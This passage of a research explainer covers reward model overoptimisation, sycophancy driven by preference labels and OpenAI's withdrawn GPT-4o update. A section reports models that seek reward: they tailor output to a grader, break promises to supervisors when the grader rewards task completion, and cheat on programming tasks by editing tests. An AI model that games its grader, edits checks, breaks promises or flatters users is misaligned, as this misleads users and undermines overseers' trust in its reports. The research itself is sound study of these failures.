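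| Replies drawn (N) | Light tail: score | Light tail: honesty | Heavy tail: score | Heavy tail: honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 16 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 56 | 0.1 |

The phrase usually doesn't appear in ten draws, so selection works almost as well as before. In a thousand draws it appears about ten times, and because the bonus has a heavy tail, the largest bonus is so far ahead of the others that honesty hardly affects which reply is selected. If the phrase always added exactly 10 points, those ten replies would tie on the bonus and honesty would help decide between them again, giving an average of about 1.1.

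A test on ordinary pairs would miss this problem. Only about 2% of random pairs contain the phrase, so the score's pairwise accuracy falls just from 75% with the light tail to 74.5% with the heavy one. The winner's own score doesn't reveal the problem either, as Wu's experiment with scrambled labels showed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, looked for heavy tails in open reward models. One gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, though its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. This is mildly reassuring, but they could examine only the scores, not the errors, and the reward models were small and are now old. They also think real errors probably depend on quality, whereas the simple formula assumes they don't.

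### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation. Measuring it with people would have taken far too many labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgement. It labelled pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

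They measured the amount of optimisation by the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which comes to 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10.0 for 60,000. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d (α − β d) for best-of-N

R(d) = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

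Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. (This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.) The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting quality at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

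The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels both raised peak quality, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same quality, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods.

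Independent normal errors would only slow the gains, so they can't explain why these curves decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the policy producing responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data but stop being better past some length.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The 2022 experiment used GPT-3 models and is now dated, but its main result has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) found the same rise and fall with methods such as direct preference optimisation, which don't use a separate reward model, so removing that model doesn't avoid the problem. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N overoptimises when N is large and the reward model's error stays fixed.

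Gao and colleagues never found a clean formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Improvement is limited by the number of labels or by the allowed KL divergence K, whichever is more restrictive. Extra optimisation doesn't help when there are too few labels, and extra labels don't help when the KL limit is too tight. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, so doubling the labels justifies raising K by only about 0.7.

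To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were noise-free, and about 95% to 96% when a third of them contradicted the gold model. Plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than its main implication, that returns diminish steeply. If the peak gain were proportional to the square root of log M, increasing the number of labels from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%.

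The formula shows how much improvement the labels can support, but not how far quality falls if developers go past that point. Aouad and colleagues reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and their labels came from a model. They leave tests with people and with real policy training to future work.

### Sycophancy and the labels that reward it

In all of these experiments the gold model is right by definition, so errors can only come from how the proxy learned from it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a second kind of overoptimisation arises when the labels differ from what people want. The best-known case is sycophancy, agreeing with users or flattering them when they need correcting.

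Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five assistants of the time. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to have written it. To find out whether human labels encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, then predicted the annotators' choices from the descriptions. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of a response being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The annotators also favoured truthful responses.

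A second test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a convincing reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test hard by picking each false reply as the best of 4,096 according to a reward model, and by not letting the crowdworkers look anything up.

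Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during reinforcement learning, while best-of-N sampling reduced others. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation, the same reward model selected less sycophantic replies, so the problem lay partly in the criterion it was applying.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, weaken the claim that annotators simply like agreement. They had a language model judge how strongly responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user was right. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less.

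| User's claim | Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is correct. The large exception is Chatbot Arena, where visitors strongly favoured responses that endorsed invalid moral claims. Annotators recruited across five countries for Community Alignment slightly disfavoured such responses, so this bias depends on who gives the labels and in what setting. Even correct agreement can do harm, because a reward model trained mostly on users who are right could learn that agreement is good in general and reward it when users are wrong.

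AI labels can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose rubrics stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised sycophancy and sometimes lowered it.

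### How training amplifies a mild preference

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a reply that endorses a user's false belief, and 40% prefer one that corrects it. A reward model that learns these preferences perfectly scores endorsement about 0.41 points higher. If the starting policy endorses the belief 20% of the time and developers set the KL penalty at 0.5, the trained policy endorses it 36% of the time. With the penalty at 0.1, it does so 94% of the time. The lower penalty turns a slight majority among annotators into nearly uniform behaviour, even though the reward model accurately predicts their preferences.

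Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For a given prompt, training makes the model more likely to endorse a false belief exactly when endorsing replies have a higher average value of exp(score / KL penalty) than corrections. With a heavy penalty, this roughly means a higher average score. With a light penalty, a few endorsing replies with very high scores can increase endorsement even if corrections score better on average. Endorsement increases little when the starting policy almost never endorses the false belief, because training has few such replies to make more likely. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every setup they tested.

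### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, 27 April, to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company combines several reward signals with different weights. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and to how recent the model's data was. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because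 users sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it includes no weights or measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. It is consistent with how weighted scores work, because adding a new signal to a total reduces the relative influence of the existing signals, even if nobody changes them.

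OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because, like the training, they relied on users' approval. The small group of users who tried the model liked it, and standard evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among its release tests and decided to go ahead. It has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

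### Telling a bad label from a badly learned one

A thumbs-up may accurately record that a user was pleased, but treating it as a record of good advice is a mistake. The first example shows a different kind of failure, in which the reward model overrated the promise of honesty even though annotators never rewarded that phrase.

Developers can tell the two apart by showing annotators the replies that win after training. Suppose the winner is a warm version of response A that opens with a promise to be honest. If annotators rate it less honest than B, the reward model has learned their labels badly, and labelling more replies of this kind should help. If they also rate it more honest than B, the labels are wrong, and collecting more of them would make the reward model more confident in the mistake. To detect wrong labels, developers need evidence from someone other than these annotators, such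 as an editor's report on the manuscript.

### Learning to please the grader

The training described so far only makes the policy more likely to write whatever scored well. A capable policy could instead learn that something is grading it and work out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a set of automatic tests or a monitor.

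Reward-seeking is hard to observe because, when the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that does what the developers intend. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that put these two aims in conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents saying, for example, that the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy uses the style it was taught the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking on that task.

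They applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, models from later stages favored the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their preferences among users, leadership and the law changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

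The clearest test concerned honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late model broke promises at close to its usual rate in the first condition, but became strikingly more honest when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty. A test involving falsified reports gave a similar result.

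The rise was smaller and less certain on some coding evaluations. All the evidence about the course of training comes from one run, mostly on short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The documents also described an automatic grader for code, so the results are only indirect evidence about a reward model for honesty. However, Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same tendency in Anthropic's report that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output to it.

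Exploiting one error in the score is a narrower habit than seeking reward in general. A policy that has learned to open with a promise of honesty will keep doing so until developers correct the score for that phrase and it stops earning reward. A reward-seeking policy would instead look for whatever the corrected score favours. It might point out the manuscript's flaw when it expects to be graded on honesty and omit the flaw when it expects a rating from the author.

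Training on exploits may still encourage the broader habit. The researchers tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests, during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On one style of code, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

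### Limiting how far the policy can drift

The KL penalty is the standard defence. In their 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty used. A penalty can stop a policy before its quality declines, but in this experiment it didn't lead to better responses at the same distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

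Heavy-tailed errors can make the KL penalty ineffective. Suppose an error gives a score of 10,000 to a reply that the original model writes one time in a million. A policy that writes it one time in a thousand raises the average score by about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006, and its other replies are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence and without becoming more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty can keep raising true quality as long as quality has no upper limit.

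They also searched directly for texts that one reward model overrated. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The KL penalty therefore made this exploit useless for that reward model.

A penalty only slows the damage from a bad label. In the false-belief example, a stronger penalty held endorsement of the belief to 36% instead of 94%, still above the initial 20%. The same penalty would also limit improvements in honesty.

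### Combining several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of the errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation, and that they work better when their members come from separate pretraining runs than when the members differ only in fine-tuning. But policies still exploited errors that all the members shared.

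Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the formula. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² [1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J]

Using five independent reward models reduces the variance to a fifth of the original, but with a correlation of 0.5 between them it falls only to 0.6, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that policies trained on an ensemble of unbiased reward models approach the best possible result as the ensemble grows, and notes that models built on the same base model may share errors.

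Disagreement between the members can signal errors that only some of them make, but not an error they all share. Five reward models that all overrate warm omissions by 2 points give the same scores as five accurate models would if warm omissions really were 2 points more honest. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell these cases apart.

### Labelling the policy's new responses

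Fresh labels address the main cause of the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, because they train the reward model on the responses the policy now produces. The researchers calculate from their reinforcement learning curve that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds β d log k to the final quality. Four rounds would add twice as much as two. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test.

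The later firefighter study, which used labels collected during training, supports the same conclusion. So do Razin and colleagues' results for reward models trained on a policy's own responses.

New labels can't correct a fault in what annotators prefer. If visitors to a chatbot site like it when a model endorses their grievances, they will also like the more skilful endorsements the next policy writes. Labels of the responses alone also can't distinguish a reward-seeking policy from a well-intentioned one, because both give answers that earn good labels.

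### Using a threshold or a constraint instead of a maximum

A developer can also pick at random among replies that score above a threshold, instead of taking the highest-scoring one. In the heavy-tailed example, the best of 1,000 replies had an average honesty of 0.1. Picking among replies that score at least 2 gives about 1.2, because most of those replies score well by being honest. This rule does worse than taking the maximum when the errors are light-tailed, giving 1.3 instead of 2.3. The threshold also has to be moderate. At a threshold of 5 in the heavy-tailed example, nearly every reply that passes contains the overrated phrase, and average honesty is close to zero again. Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens in general as the threshold rises, if the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed.

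A constraint can also target one known failure. Shapira and colleagues derive the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary trained one without being more sycophantic than the starting policy. This means subtracting a penalty from the scores of replies that endorse the user's false belief. In the 60 to 40 example, subtracting 0.41 points would keep endorsement at 20%. Unlike the KL penalty, ensembles and fresh labels, this corrects for a preference that annotators really have. But someone has to recognise the fault first and be able to detect both the false belief and the endorsement. The constraint also doesn't reduce the original 20%.

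A minimum honesty score doesn't help if annotators misjudge honesty. Response A will meet the minimum if they all think it is honest, whether or not it is.

### Errors that every annotator shares

Annotators often work under the same conditions, so they can make the same mistakes. If none of them sees the manuscript, most will miss the flaw that response A leaves out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that such conditions can bias annotators in the same direction, and that agreement checks won't remove the bias. In this example, high agreement would look like a sign of quality. Afrin and Shihab's proof concerns reward models and LLM judges, but the reasoning also applies to people, since no one can tell from the labels alone whether the annotators were all correct or all made the same mistake.

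The solution is evidence from another source. Afrin and Shihab suggest comparing the scores with two independent measures of quality that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a judge not used in training. For the author's question, developers could commission manuscripts and plant flaws in them. They would then know which replies conceal a serious problem, regardless of what annotators think.

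Researchers can plant flaws in a manuscript to check whether a reply leaves something out. This method can't show whether sparing a hobbyist's feelings counts as dishonest, because there is no hidden fact to compare with the annotators' answers. A reward-seeking policy that detects the test could also give frank feedback on the planted manuscript and still flatter the next author.
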